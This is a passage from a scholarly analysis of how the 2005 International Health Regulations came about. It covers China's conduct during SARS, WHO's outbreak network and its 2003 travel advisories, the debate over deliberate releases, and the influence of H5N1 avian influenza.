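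Much of what China did after SARS was for its own people. Chan and colleagues report that government spending on public health rose by 23 per cent in 2003 and almost doubled between 2002 and 2006. Foreign critics had asked for honest reports, not a better-funded health system, although better surveillance served both purposes.

Foreign opinion also seems to have mattered. Wen publicly linked the new approach to China's reputation as a responsible state that same month. Chan and colleagues, who interviewed three senior Chinese health officials in 2009, list loss of face as one reason China later cooperated with international bodies. The Politburo met the day after Bekedam's press conference, but Jiang's letter had already been circulating for more than a week, so the timing does not show whether foreign opinion prompted the meeting. Foreign and domestic pressure also reinforced each other.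 Davies and colleagues observe that people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore judged their own governments largely by what WHO said about them.

If China lost its reputation mainly because of anger at home, other governments had less to learn from the loss. A government that could keep its people from hearing about an outbreak, or did not depend on their trust, might still expect to get away with hiding one.

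### How lasting the change was

China's later record is mixed. In 2008 it was slow to report an outbreak of enterovirus 71, which infected more than 27,000 people and killed 34, though the government denied hiding it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic it was open about its measures but went further than WHO advised. It quarantined whole planeloads of passengers if one person had symptoms, and WHO asked it to justify holding travellers from Mexico. In 2013 it handled a new avian influenza, H7N9, much better, helped by a new online system that covered more than 90 per cent of rural hospitals. Chinese scientists had sequenced the virus by 19 March, the government told WHO of all its cases on 31 March, and by 11 April it had shared virus sequences and samples.

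Goldizen interprets this record with a scale developed by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. A state that joins an international body may begin by copying other members, then follow the rules to win approval, and finally come to believe in them. Goldizen places China between the last two stages and sees no sign that it had accepted all of WHO's norms. Chan and colleagues likewise find that China preferred to work with other governments and UN agencies, and had little tolerance for independent groups that might weaken its control. A state that mainly wants approval will probably report an outbreak it expects others to discover, but may not report one it expects to keep secret.

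Such a government can respond to an embarrassment like SARS by reporting sooner or by making exposure less likely. China built the new reporting system, but Fidler already saw signs in the summer of 2003 that heavy censorship was returning. Some commentators had asked whether SARS would be "China's Chernobyl", because many believed the 1986 Soviet nuclear accident had hastened political reform, but no reform on that scale followed in China.

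The accusations returned in early 2020. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a disease resembling SARS, and the authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. Critics saw a repeat of 2003, and the dispute contributed to the legal reforms that followed COVID-19. China was much faster than in 2003 in one respect: its scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, within weeks of the first known cases. But Li's treatment is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that China's change since 2003 was shallow, because WHO's use of unofficial reports depends on people like him being free to speak. The 2005 Regulations had not prevented this, but they allowed critics in 2020 to accuse China of breaking a rule it had accepted.

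## WHO's leadership and its readiness to act without a mandate

On 2 April 2003, WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, although no regulation gave it the power to do so. Two years later, its member states wrote such a power into international law. WHO's officials may therefore have brought about much of the reform themselves, by designing a new way to control outbreaks and using it before governments had agreed to it.

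### The outbreak network

Fidler writes that from the early twentieth century, governments had used international health bodies largely to pass reports of disease to one another. In the 1990s WHO's staff began to look for outbreaks themselves. They collected rumours from aid organisations, the news media and electronic discussion groups, according to *Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. They also used the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian government system that searched online for reports of disease. *Hot Spots in a Wired World* estimates that about 65 per cent of the world's first news of outbreaks came from informal sources.

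Rumours were useful only if someone checked them, so WHO's staff asked the government concerned whether a report was true. If it was, they warned other health authorities and offered help. Partner institutions could then send doctors, epidemiologists or laboratory specialists. This arrangement began in 1997 and became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network in April 2000, managed by Mike Ryan, an Irish doctor. At a conference in Atlanta in March 2002, WHO (2002) described the network as a partnership of 110 institutions and other networks.

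WHO reported that it and its partners investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries between January 1998 and March 2002, or about ten a month. Heymann wrote that more than 50 outbreaks a year led to a coordinated international response, so many of the others probably needed little outside help. These figures measure the network's activity and reach, but not whether it ended outbreaks sooner.

Still, by 2003 many health ministries had dealt with WHO over an outbreak they had not reported themselves. Davies and colleagues note that the network was at first especially popular with poorer countries that had frequent outbreaks. When the World Health Assembly endorsed it in May 2001, only China's delegation expressed reservations.

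The network had limits. In his foreword to a book by Fidler, Heymann recalls that it detected an outbreak in Guangdong in late 2002, which turned out to be influenza. SARS was already spreading in the province by then. When WHO's staff picked up reports of an unusual pneumonia in January, they could only ask China about it, and China did not answer.

### Disease as a shared security problem

Heymann, an American epidemiologist, had worked on smallpox in India and spent about 13 years in Africa for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. After he took charge of the revision in 1995, he wanted the world to be able to detect and respond to a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours. He also wanted reporting to become "expected and respected", even when it cost a country money.

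To persuade governments, WHO's staff increasingly described infectious disease as a security threat. In a 2001 report to the Assembly, the secretariat argued that migration, tourism, the food trade and urban growth had made an outbreak in one country a potential concern for all. It called the goal "global health security". In this view, a rich country could not protect itself at its border and needed other countries to find and stop outbreaks where they began.

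Presenting disease as a security threat was risky for an organisation that wanted more cooperation. The political scientist Stefan Elbe points out that governments that see disease as a threat to national security may compete, for example by stockpiling medicines for their own people. WHO's staff tried to avoid this by insisting that the danger was common to all countries and that only joint action would work. Their argument also gave WHO a larger role, since someone had to collect the reports and coordinate the response.

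Academics and a small but vocal group of member states later criticised the emphasis on security. The secretariat responded by playing it down (Kamradt-Scott, 2015, *Global Health Security and Its Discontents*). But during the revision, the Assembly had used much the same language in its own resolution of May 2001.

### The alerts and advisories of 2003

On 28 February 2003 Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, recognised that an American businessman in hospital there had an unfamiliar disease. By 10 March more than 20 of the hospital's staff were ill. Urbani later died of SARS. On 12 March WHO issued its first global alert, which described the outbreaks in Guangdong, Hong Kong and Viet Nam.

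Over the next three days, seven more countries reported possible cases. Singapore's government asked WHO for urgent help in isolating a doctor who was flying home from New York and might be infected. On 15 March Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's Director-General and a former prime minister of Norway, issued a second alert. It named the disease, gave doctors guidance on recognising it and warned travellers about the symptoms.

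WHO's advice became stricter as the disease spread. On 27 March it asked airports in affected areas to screen departing passengers for symptoms and for contact with SARS patients. Six days later it advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, and it extended this advice to Beijing, Shanxi and Toronto on 23 April and to Taiwan in May. Heymann explains that these warnings were for places where health officials could not trace every case to a known chain of infection.

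Davies and colleagues write that Brundtland also issued the warning of 2 April because the Chinese government had failed to contain the disease and still insisted that most patients had ordinary atypical pneumonia. She limited the warning to Hong Kong and one province, which limited the economic harm. The next day, China let a WHO team travel to Guangdong, after refusing to let a team go in February. The timing suggests that the warning put pressure on China, though WHO and China may already have agreed on the visit.

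Heymann also defended the advisories as a way to replace worse advice. Some governments had already issued their own warnings for reasons that had little to do with the risk of infection. One told its citizens not to go to Viet Nam because it could not guarantee them a flight home if they fell ill. An assessment from WHO could make such warnings more reasonable, much as the maximum measures in the 1969 Regulations were meant to keep trade restrictions reasonable.

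### Sparing the countries that reported openly

WHO never advised travellers to avoid Singapore or Viet Nam, although both had outbreaks. Davies and colleagues, relying on a report by WHO's regional office, call this partly a political decision. WHO's staff judged the risk to travellers to be low in both countries. In Singapore, about 90 per cent of infections occurred in hospitals and households. But the staff also wanted to reward governments that had reported their cases fully.

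Canada reported its cases openly, but WHO still issued an advisory for Toronto, over Canada's formal protest. WHO had medical reasons for the advisory, but it had no published procedure for such decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much weight it gave to the disease and how much to a government's behaviour.

Rewarding openness made sense, because governments had long feared that reporting an outbreak would ruin their trade. But travellers read health warnings to learn how dangerous a place is. If WHO withheld warnings to reward honest governments, its advice would be less reliable, and it would lose some of the trust that made the reward valuable. WHO may have avoided this problem in 2003 because both countries controlled their outbreaks.

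WHO's public praise was a further reward, because it strengthened governments at home as well as abroad.

### The legal basis

The 1969 Regulations did not cover SARS, so they did not limit what WHO could say about it. The rule that WHO could act only on information from the affected government applied to just the three listed diseases.

WHO's constitution offered some support for its actions. It makes WHO the coordinating authority on international health work and lists giving information and advice among its functions. Brundtland's warnings were advice, since no airline or traveller had to follow them. But the constitution assigns these functions to the organisation as a whole. It lets the Assembly make recommendations to member states, and lets the Executive Board authorise the Director-General to take emergency steps against epidemics. It does not explicitly allow a Director-General to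 tell the public to stay away from a member state.

The legal basis was therefore stronger for some of WHO's actions than for others. In 2001, the Assembly had approved the use of unofficial reports. Alerting doctors to a new disease was close to WHO's ordinary work. The advisories against travel to named places were the boldest step, because they could greatly harm a government that had not agreed to them.

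Member states had objected to a much smaller show of independence in 1970, when Director-General Marcolino Candau announced Guinea's cholera outbreak. In 2003, most of them supported Brundtland. At the Assembly in May, they asked the Director-General to continue using unofficial reports and issuing alerts. In a separate resolution on SARS, they asked one another to report cases promptly and give WHO the information it requested. Both resolutions made it much harder to argue that WHO had acted against its members' wishes, though neither could provide legal authority for the April warnings.

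### How practice became law

Heymann and Guénaël Rodier, two of the WHO officials who had led the revision of the International Health Regulations, co-wrote *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007). The paper lists the use of unofficial reports, requests for verification and recommendations to contain disease among WHO's new powers under the 2005 Regulations. WHO had already done all three in 2003. The Regulations gave these practices a legal basis but also added controls.

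| WHO's practice in 2003 | Authority at the time | Power in the 2005 Regulations | Control on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting unofficial reports | Assembly resolution of 2001 | Article 9 | WHO must consult the affected state and try to verify the report before acting on it |
| Asking governments about rumours | No duty to reply about SARS | Article 10 | WHO must offer to work with the state; if it refuses, WHO may tell other states when the risk justifies it |
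| Warning other countries | General functions in WHO's constitution | Article 11 | WHO must consult the affected state before making information public |
| Treating an outbreak as a worldwide threat | No legal category | Article 12 | The Director-General must consult the state and hear the Emergency Committee |
| Advising against travel | No express authority | Article 15 | The Director-General must hear the Emergency Committee; recommendations expire after three months unless renewed |

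In 2004, governments insisted on an Emergency Committee of experts. The January draft that year would have left travel recommendations to the Director-General alone. Under the final text, the Director-General and the affected state have 48 hours to agree on whether an event is an emergency. If they cannot agree, the Director-General must consult the committee before deciding.

The committee is a fairly weak control on the Director-General, who chooses its members from a list of experts, though at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The committee only gives advice, which the Director-General may reject. It mainly forces the Director-General to explain the case to outsiders and to hear the government that would suffer from the decision.

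Under these rules, Brundtland would have had to consult China before she issued the warning of 2 April. After up to two days of talks, she would have had to convene a committee and let China present its view. That could have delayed the warning by several days while infected people kept travelling. In return, China would have had a duty to answer WHO's questions in January, which might have made the warning unnecessary. Canada could have made its case before WHO advised against travel to Toronto, rather than afterwards.

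Davies and colleagues suggest that the new procedure may have left the Director-General less free to announce an outbreak than Brundtland was in 2003, and that governments arguably intended this. A Director-General who follows the procedure now has clear authority to speak, but a government can object if she skips a step.

### Persuasion, disobedience or emergency rule

Political scientists disagree about what WHO's conduct in 2003 shows. Adam Kamradt-Scott regards the secretariat as a norm entrepreneur, first in *The WHO Secretariat, Norm Entrepreneurship, and Global Disease Outbreak Control* (2010) and then, with Davies and Rushton, in *Disease Diplomacy*. In this account, WHO's officials had influence because governments trusted their expertise and saw them as serving health rather than any one country. They used that trust to teach governments that another country's outbreak was also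 their own problem. The officials' main ideas appear in WHO's papers years before governments accepted them, which is good evidence that the officials shaped the reform.

It is less clear that WHO officials changed what governments wanted. Governments accepted the duty to report, which protected each of them from other countries' silence. But they refused to give WHO the final word on measures at their own borders, which the officials had also argued for. Governments may simply have chosen the proposals that suited them.

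Cortell and Peterson (2009), in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both*, use a theory that economists first developed for employers and employees. The member states, as principals, delegate work to an agent, here the secretariat. Because the principals cannot watch or correct everything, the agent has some freedom, called slack, to do things they did not ask for. Cortell and Peterson link the amount of slack to how an organisation recruits its staff and how its members vote. In a working paper, *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, they accept that states create international organisations for their own purposes, but argue that officials are more than the states' servants.

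WHO fits this description well. Its staff are mostly health professionals with goals of their own. The Assembly did not meet between the first alert on 12 March and 19 May, so for more than two months member states could not use it to collectively overrule Brundtland. The theory also predicts that principals will tighten their control after an agent surprises them, as governments did through the Emergency Committee.

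It is hard to show that WHO disobeyed its member states, because there were 192 of them and a warning that angered Canada could be exactly what another government wanted. If most members approved, Brundtland had gone beyond her written instructions but had probably served most of them well.

Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen are more critical in *WHO Decides on the Exception?* (2014), comparing WHO to a government that takes special powers in a crisis and then keeps them. In 2003, Brundtland claimed an authority that nobody had given her, and the danger made it hard for anyone to object. The 2005 Regulations then made that authority permanent and let the Director-General decide when an emergency exists, and therefore when the authority applies.

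The comparison has limits, because a government can arrest people or close a border in an emergency, while WHO can only issue temporary recommendations that states may ignore. But advice can do serious damage if enough people follow it. Toronto's hotels lost business even though no traveller was obliged to obey WHO. The 2005 Regulations give a government no way to challenge such advice in court or to claim compensation if it proves wrong.

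Cortell and Peterson's theory fits the final text best. Governments kept the powers that had been useful to them and put controls on the ones that had alarmed them. Kamradt-Scott (2015) similarly writes in *Concluding Remarks* that member states adopted several of the practices that had worked against SARS, but were worried about the secretariat's independence and used the revision to add new legal controls. Persuasion more convincingly explains where the proposals came from and why governments had them ready when SARS arrived.

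### The chair's text

WHO's officials also helped finish the negotiations. The first session, in November 2004, produced a compilation of drafts by the six co-chairs of three working groups, with many passages still in dispute. Delegates could not agree to let Whelan, the chair, write a new version, but some asked her for one later that month.

Whelan wrote the text with a small group of the WHO officials who had worked most closely on the negotiations. They went through the Regulations article by article, trying different wordings and leaving out proposals that seemed unlikely to win general agreement. The text she presented on 20 January 2005 had only six main points still in brackets, including the definition of disease, the protection of personal data and the right of states to make reservations. She told delegates they could still reopen any part of it.

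The officials thus helped decide which proposals to drop and what a compromise might look like. This gave them considerable influence, though they could not impose anything. When the second session opened in February, the regional groups accepted the text as a basis for discussion. Delegates worked so quickly that they nearly finished that week. Late on 26 February the talks slowed, partly because some delegates had no instructions from home on the remaining points. Whelan adjourned the session early the next morning.

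Between the first two sessions, WHO's special envoy for the revision, David Byrne, visited several capitals to keep governments interested. Byrne was an Irish politician and former European commissioner for health, so he could reach ministers more easily than a technical expert. He argued that every country should cooperate out of self-interest because infectious diseases threatened them all. Whelan calls his work useful but does not name any government that changed its position because of it.

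She also thought the talks had benefited from receiving less scrutiny than foreign policy usually does. Many of the issues were political, but governments regarded WHO as a technical forum, and most of the participants were health officials, lawyers or diplomats who dealt with WHO regularly. She praised the secretariat's experts for having only one aim, a strong set of rules. Having worked with them for months may have influenced her view, but she was a diplomat, not a member of WHO's staff, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

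### Why leadership was not enough

The secretariat had tried to get new Regulations for seven years before SARS, with the same main argument and many of the same people. It proposed a draft in 1998 that governments did not support and a better plan in 2002 that few governments commented on. This suggests that skilled officials could not have brought about the reform alone, since they had not done so earlier or even persuaded more governments to take part.

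WHO's own leaders had not always pushed for reform either. Davies and colleagues report that revision of the International Health Regulations became a lower priority after Brundtland took office as Director-General in 1998, when the tobacco treaty came first and, as Ryan recalled, WHO was turning towards global policy and health systems. Before SARS, Brundtland had done little to advance the rules that would have authorised the risky actions she took during the outbreak.

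Brundtland and Heymann had also left their posts before the negotiations began. Lee Jong-wook succeeded Brundtland in July 2003, and Heymann moved to WHO's campaign against polio. Brundtland and Heymann's decisions during the outbreak may have influenced the governments that later negotiated, but their personal leadership cannot explain how the talks succeeded. The experienced staff who stayed, and the plan they had already written, better explain that success.

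These objections do not make the secretariat unimportant. Leadership may work only when governments are already worried, so it could fail before a crisis and still succeed during one. Officials were also making some progress before SARS, as the Executive Board's January 2003 text shows, though that text committed governments only to negotiate.

### SARS without the secretariat

If WHO had not had a plan ready, governments would probably still have changed the 1969 Regulations after SARS, but less extensively. The quickest remedy was to add SARS to the list of diseases, as governments had done with typhus and smallpox in 1926. That would have required China to report the next case of SARS, but not the next unknown disease. A working group that had to design a new system from scratch could hardly have finished by May 2005.

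The effect of having no outbreak network is harder to judge. The virus had reached Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto before the alerts, and each had dozens or hundreds of cases. Most countries that found their first cases after the alerts had only a few, perhaps because their hospitals knew what to look for. Taiwan was an exception. Chance also played a part, since most patients infected few people and a small number infected many.

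Without WHO's warnings, SARS might have spread further and frightened governments more. This could have increased demand for new rules but reduced support for giving WHO a central role in them. Governments that had seen WHO fail would have had reason to work through a smaller group, such as the health security initiative that eight countries and the European Commission had set up in 2001. Such a group could have shared information among rich countries, but it could not have bound China, which was not a member. WHO had nearly universal membership, and in July 2003 it could also say that it had led a successful response.

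WHO's share of that success is uncertain. Heymann counts 152 experts from institutions in 17 countries who worked in the affected places, and credits the network with linking the laboratories and doctors who studied the virus. But local hospitals and health departments did most of the patient isolation and contact tracing, and nobody has shown that the travel advisories reduced infections. Governments' belief that WHO had done well mattered more for the reform than how much WHO had actually contributed.

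A more cautious Director-General might have issued the alerts but not the travel advisories. Doctors would have received the same medical information, and governments would still have had to consider the economic losses, China's silence and the 2002 plan. They would probably have reached a similar agreement, but with a less detailed procedure for travel advice, because they would have had less experience of how much such advice could cost.

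## Fear of bioterrorism and of avian influenza

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. These attacks may have helped to bring about the Executive Board's plan of January 2003. From late 2003, H5N1 avian influenza spread through poultry in eastern Asia and killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The Assembly had already given its mandate in May 2003, so H5N1 could have influenced the negotiations but not the decision to hold them.

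### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill. All the patients were in the United States, and anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so stricter international reporting rules would not have helped. But the letters came within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, and governments began to worry about what terrorists could do with a contagious disease such as smallpox.

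The attack was also hard to distinguish from a natural illness at first. After doctors in Florida diagnosed the first patient in early October, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, mentioned that the man had recently drunk from a stream. Health departments need much the same doctors and laboratories to detect a deliberate outbreak as a natural one. WHO's staff had wanted better surveillance for years and could now also present it as a defence against terrorism.

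Governments had worried about biological weapons before 2001. Davies and colleagues mention Iraq's stockpiles, revealed in 1991, and Russia's admission a year later that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme throughout the Cold War. In March 1995, two months before the Assembly asked for new Regulations, the Aum Shinrikyo sect released poison gas in the Tokyo subway. In April 2001 the WHO secretariat warned the Assembly that someone might spread disease deliberately. The Assembly endorsed WHO's outbreak network the following month, in resolution WHA54.14. The anthrax letters cannot have prompted that resolution, because the first went out about four months later.

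The letters probably influenced resolution WHA55.16, which the Assembly passed on 18 May 2002. The resolution dealt with natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate attacks together, and urged governments to treat any deliberate attack, even a local one, as a threat to health worldwide. But WHO had already suggested in February 2001 that chemical and nuclear risks be covered. Without the letters, governments might have been slower to accept the wider scope, but WHO would still have proposed it.

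At least some governments on WHO's Executive Board must also have wanted terrorism mentioned, since the Board added a clause on it to the draft resolution of January 2003. However, the clause is in the preamble, which lists terrorism among several reasons for the revision, along with the growth of travel and trade. The paragraphs that set up the working group and set 2005 as the target for adoption do not mention terrorism.

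### New money and new supporters

Fear of bioterrorism greatly increased funding for public health, especially in the United States. The US health department's budget for defence against biological attacks rose from about 300 million dollars in 2001 to about 3 billion in 2002. Much of the increase went to state health departments and laboratories, which could also use the new staff and equipment for ordinary outbreaks.

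Fear of bioterrorism also led rich countries to cooperate more closely. In November 2001 health ministers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Ottawa with the European Commission and founded the Global Health Security Initiative. They agreed to work together on vaccines, laboratory tests and emergency plans, with technical advice from WHO. In December 2002 they added pandemic influenza to the programme. Disease surveillance now interested defence and intelligence officials, who had far more influence in their governments than the health officials who had worked on the revision since 1995.

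Davies and colleagues write that WHO's outbreak network gained wide support among richer countries after the anthrax letters. So when SARS appeared, WHO already had the backing of many of the governments whose laboratories and experts it needed.

The new interest also had drawbacks. *Disease Diplomacy* lists the September attacks, the "war on terror", the approach of war in Iraq and the talks on biological weapons among the events that distracted governments and WHO from the revision. Rich countries could also work together to prepare for an attack without waiting for all of WHO's members to agree. *Exploring the International Arena of Global Public Health Surveillance* argues that the case for global surveillance had shifted from public health towards foreign policy, security and economic interests, and that this put the impartiality of WHO's secretariat at risk. A health ministry that suspected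 WHO of gathering information for another country's security services would have had good reason to share less with WHO.

Fear of bioterrorism does not seem to have been enough to end the delay. In 2002, WHO again postponed its target date for the revision, and few governments sent comments on its proposals. Fear of terrorism may still have encouraged the Executive Board to set a firm date in January, but the text does not show whether it did or whether a few members simply wanted terrorism on the list of threats.

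According to The New York Times' *WHO Vows to Overhaul Health Regulations* (2003), the US delegate, David Hohman, argued in May 2003 for replacing the 1969 Regulations, which he called "obviously insufficient" given rapid migration, new infections and the threat of bioterrorism. He also asked for a balance between disease control, individual liberties and the right to trade. SARS was by then in its third month as an international crisis, so his remark cannot show how hard the United States would have pushed for reform because of terrorism alone.

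### The dispute over deliberate releases

WHO's January 2004 draft contained an article on deliberate attacks. If a government had evidence that someone had intentionally released a biological, chemical or radiological agent on its territory, it would have to give WHO all relevant health information, materials and samples. WHO would use them to verify what had happened and respond. The article was still in the September 2004 draft, and delegates argued about it until the last night of the negotiations.

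Whelan connects the dispute with weaknesses in arms control. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. Negotiators had spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. Governments that Washington distrusted had reason to fear that the health rules might become another way to accuse them of making weapons.

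The United States wanted to keep the article and proposed amendments to it at the first session in November 2004. Fidler reports that Brazil wanted to delete it, as did Iran, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. In early 2005, after a meeting in Montevideo, ten South American countries, including Brazil and Argentina, jointly argued that the article was unnecessary because the general duty to report would already apply to an attack that endangered health in other countries.

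Some governments also doubted that the Regulations should cover chemical and radiological accidents, since other organisations and treaties already dealt with them. WHO's secretariat answered that people often fall ill before anyone knows the cause, so a doctor who sees the first patients may not be able to tell a poison from an infection. If the rules covered only infectious diseases, a government might wait for a laboratory result before reporting. WHO also commissioned a legal study, written mostly by Fidler, which found few conflicts with other treaties. The secretariat rewrote the provisions concerned and added duties to cooperate with other organisations. This objection was fairly easy to answer because it was about who should do the work rather than who might face accusations.

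In December 2004, between the first and second sessions, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General made the dispute harder to resolve. It proposed that WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. Under the proposal, the Council could send experts who would report directly to it, and could order states to cooperate with WHO. Graham Pearson, a specialist in biological arms control, warned that this was "treading on dangerous ground", because WHO depends on a reputation for political neutrality. Whelan was trying to get more than 190 countries to accept binding duties voluntarily, and the prospect of Council enforcement made that harder. Someone explained to the officials in New York preparing the Secretary-General's response to the panel how sensitive the health talks were.

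The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, still supported the idea in March 2005, when he said he was ready, in consultation with the Director-General, to bring an overwhelming outbreak to the Security Council's attention if it threatened international peace. Whelan had left the article in square brackets in her own draft, and the February session had not settled it. When delegates met again on 12 May, three groups of issues were still open: the treatment of outbreaks that were not natural, additional restrictions by individual states, and the closing articles on reservations and entry into force.

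Delegates settled the matter by rewriting the article without any mention of an attack. It became Article 7 of the 2005 Regulations.

| | Draft article, 2004 | Article 7, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A state has evidence of an intentional release on its territory | A state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual health event that may be an emergency of international concern |
| Cause of the event | A biological, chemical or radiological agent, released deliberately | Any, "irrespective of origin or source" |
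| What the state must give WHO | Health information, materials and samples | Health information |

Each side could accept the new wording. Iran and the South American countries had got rid of the references to deliberate attacks and the duty to hand over samples. The United States still had rules that covered attacks, because the wording applied to any cause. On the day the Assembly adopted the text, the US government stated that the Regulations applied to all health threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Fidler considers this an accurate reading.

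He also finds it unclear what Article 7 adds to the general duty to report, since states using the decision chart already consider whether an event is unusual or unexpected. This largely supports the South American argument that a separate article was unnecessary. Accepting a vague article that repeated another duty was perhaps a small concession for an agreement, but delegates took three sessions to settle on it.

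The final text also keeps WHO out of arms control. The Regulations restrict WHO's work to public health risks, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. WHO can ask what is making people ill and advise on stopping it, but it does not have to decide who caused the outbreak or whether a state has broken a treaty. The Security Council can still decide these questions, because the Regulations cannot limit its powers under the UN Charter. In June 2005 China questioned whether the Council should deal with contagious diseases. Fidler calls this argument weak, because the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace, but he thinks China might veto action on a natural epidemic.

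Fear of bioterrorism both helped and hindered the revision. It persuaded richer governments to support disease surveillance and gave the United States a strong interest in the outcome, but it led to one of the disputes that Fidler says prolonged the talks. An argument based on SARS gave other governments no such reason to resist, because nobody suspected that a duty to report a new pneumonia was really about weapons.

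### H5N1 in Asia

H5N1 killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997. In December 2003, South Korea reported the virus in poultry, and over the next two months Viet Nam, Japan, Thailand, Cambodia, Laos, Indonesia and China did the same. The disease and the culls meant to stop it killed more than 100 million birds. Thailand, one of the world's largest chicken exporters, blamed other diseases for weeks before it confirmed H5N1 on 23 January 2004. Importers such as Japan and the European Union then banned its poultry.

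The human cases were few but very severe. WHO's count rose between the negotiating sessions, especially before the last one:

| Negotiating session | Human cases since January 2004 | Deaths | Date of WHO's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | 44 | 32 | 25 October 2004 |
| February 2005 | 55 | 42 | 2 February 2005 |
| May 2005 | 97 | 53 | 19 May 2005 |

Viet Nam had 76 of the 97 cases and 37 of the deaths, Thailand had 17 cases and 12 deaths, and all four patients in Cambodia died. Nearly all the patients whose source of infection was known had caught the virus from birds. In Thailand in September 2004, however, an eleven-year-old girl who fell ill after contact with chickens probably infected her aunt and her mother, who had come from another province to nurse her. The virus did not spread further.

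Experts feared that H5N1 would change so that it could spread easily between people. The share of patients who died fell from about three quarters in early February 2005 to just over half in May, which could have been a sign that the virus was adapting to humans. On 6 and 7 May, the week before the final session, experts met in Manila to discuss this and other changes in northern Viet Nam, including larger clusters of cases. They could not rule out that the virus had begun to spread more easily between people.

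Forecasts of deaths in a pandemic varied enormously. In late 2004 Klaus Stöhr, who led WHO's influenza programme, estimated two to seven million. Shigeru Omi, WHO's director for the Western Pacific, said the number could reach 100 million in the worst case. In May 2005 the American epidemiologist Michael Osterholm published an estimate of 180 to 360 million. Much of the difference came from which past pandemic forecasters used for comparison. The lowest estimates were based on a pandemic about as mild as that of 1957, while Osterholm used the death rate of 1918. Nobody knew which was the better guide, or whether H5N1 would cause a pandemic.

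Even governments that doubted the highest forecast had reason to want early warning, because the lowest still implied thousands of times more deaths than SARS had caused. Influenza also spreads faster than SARS, and people can pass it on before they have symptoms. Isolating patients would therefore have been less effective against it, which made early warning more important.

### How H5N1 affected the text

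The clearest sign of H5N1's influence on the 2005 Regulations is the entry for human influenza caused by a new subtype. WHO's draft of January 2004 had no list of diseases in its decision chart. Some governments wanted a fixed list and others wanted none, so by September WHO had added a short list as a compromise. Governments would have to report even a single case of any disease on it. The list included smallpox, polio and SARS, but not influenza. Whelan's draft of January 2005 left the chart unchanged because a group of experts was due to review it. The group met on 17 and 18 February and added new subtypes of influenza, and the Assembly later adopted the group's version.

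Preben Aavitsland, a Norwegian doctor, chaired the group. Five days before it met, the British Medical Journal published an editorial he had co-written with Johan Giesecke, a former manager of the revision, and others. *Proposed new International Health Regulations* (Nicoll, Jones and colleagues, 2005) called for agreement on the Regulations to protect the world from pandemic influenza, and warned that no country, however wealthy, could make itself safe from infections that emerged elsewhere. At least one person in a position to influence the list was therefore thinking about a pandemic, though this does not show who proposed the entry.

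The entry made a limited difference, because a human case of H5N1 would usually have been reportable anyway. Such a case was serious and unusual, and meeting two of the four criteria in the decision chart is enough. But a health ministry applying the chart could argue about each criterion. The list removed that room for argument, so the ministry had to report even a single farmer infected by a chicken.

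Avian influenza was also prominent in statements about the Regulations when the Assembly adopted them. WHO mentioned it alongside SARS that day, as did a UN statement published in Scoop's *UN Health Assembly Approves New Regulations for Public Health Emergencies* (2005). *Health assembly adopts new regulations for tackling emergencies* (Ress, 2005) put avian influenza first among the emergencies the rules were meant for. The resolution adopting the Regulations, however, recalled the Assembly's earlier decisions on SARS and deliberate attacks but did not mention avian influenza. The Assembly passed a separate resolution on preparing for a pandemic.

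Officials explaining new rules to journalists would naturally mention whatever disease was in the news that month, whether or not it had influenced the negotiators. A resolution's preamble, by contrast, tends to leave out recent worries because it mostly cites earlier resolutions.

In his March 2005 plan for UN reform, which covered development, security and human rights, Annan also called on governments to agree on the Regulations at the Assembly in May. He discussed bringing outbreaks before the Security Council, an idea that was part of the debate about deliberate attacks. His appeal added to the pressure for an agreement, but it is not evidence that influenza in particular persuaded governments to agree.

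H5N1 had a clearer effect after the vote. The Regulations were not due to come into force until June 2007, but by early 2006 the virus had reached birds in Europe and Africa and killed people in Turkey. In May 2006 the Assembly asked governments to comply immediately with the parts of the Regulations relevant to avian and pandemic influenza. These included the duty to report human cases of a new subtype, the appointment of national contacts, and the rules on sharing and verifying information.

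Compliance with these parts was voluntary until 2007. Governments could still reject the Regulations or make reservations until December 2006, even if they began complying early. The 2006 decision therefore committed them to little. Still, it shows that fear of influenza was enough to make them act faster than the legal timetable required, two years after the last known case of SARS.

### Did influenza keep the policy window open?

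In John Kingdon's model, the policy window that SARS opened could have closed before May 2005, and H5N1 arrived around the time governments' attention might have been fading. Fidler wrote in April 2004 that SARS and avian influenza had both made international cooperation on health more important, and in 2005 he described the H5N1 outbreak as another boost to the revision. When delegates were in Geneva in February 2005, the SARS outbreak was over, but people in Viet Nam were dying of influenza.

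H5N1 plays a smaller part in accounts of the negotiations. Delegates cited SARS more than any other example, and Whelan does not mention avian influenza at all. When the February session ended without a final text, there was a danger that governments would reopen points they had already agreed. Whelan gives three reasons why they did not: the overall balance of the text looked acceptable, the remaining problems could be solved, and delegates feared that the talks would get bogged down indefinitely if they continued past the Assembly in May. The 2003 mandate had set that deadline.

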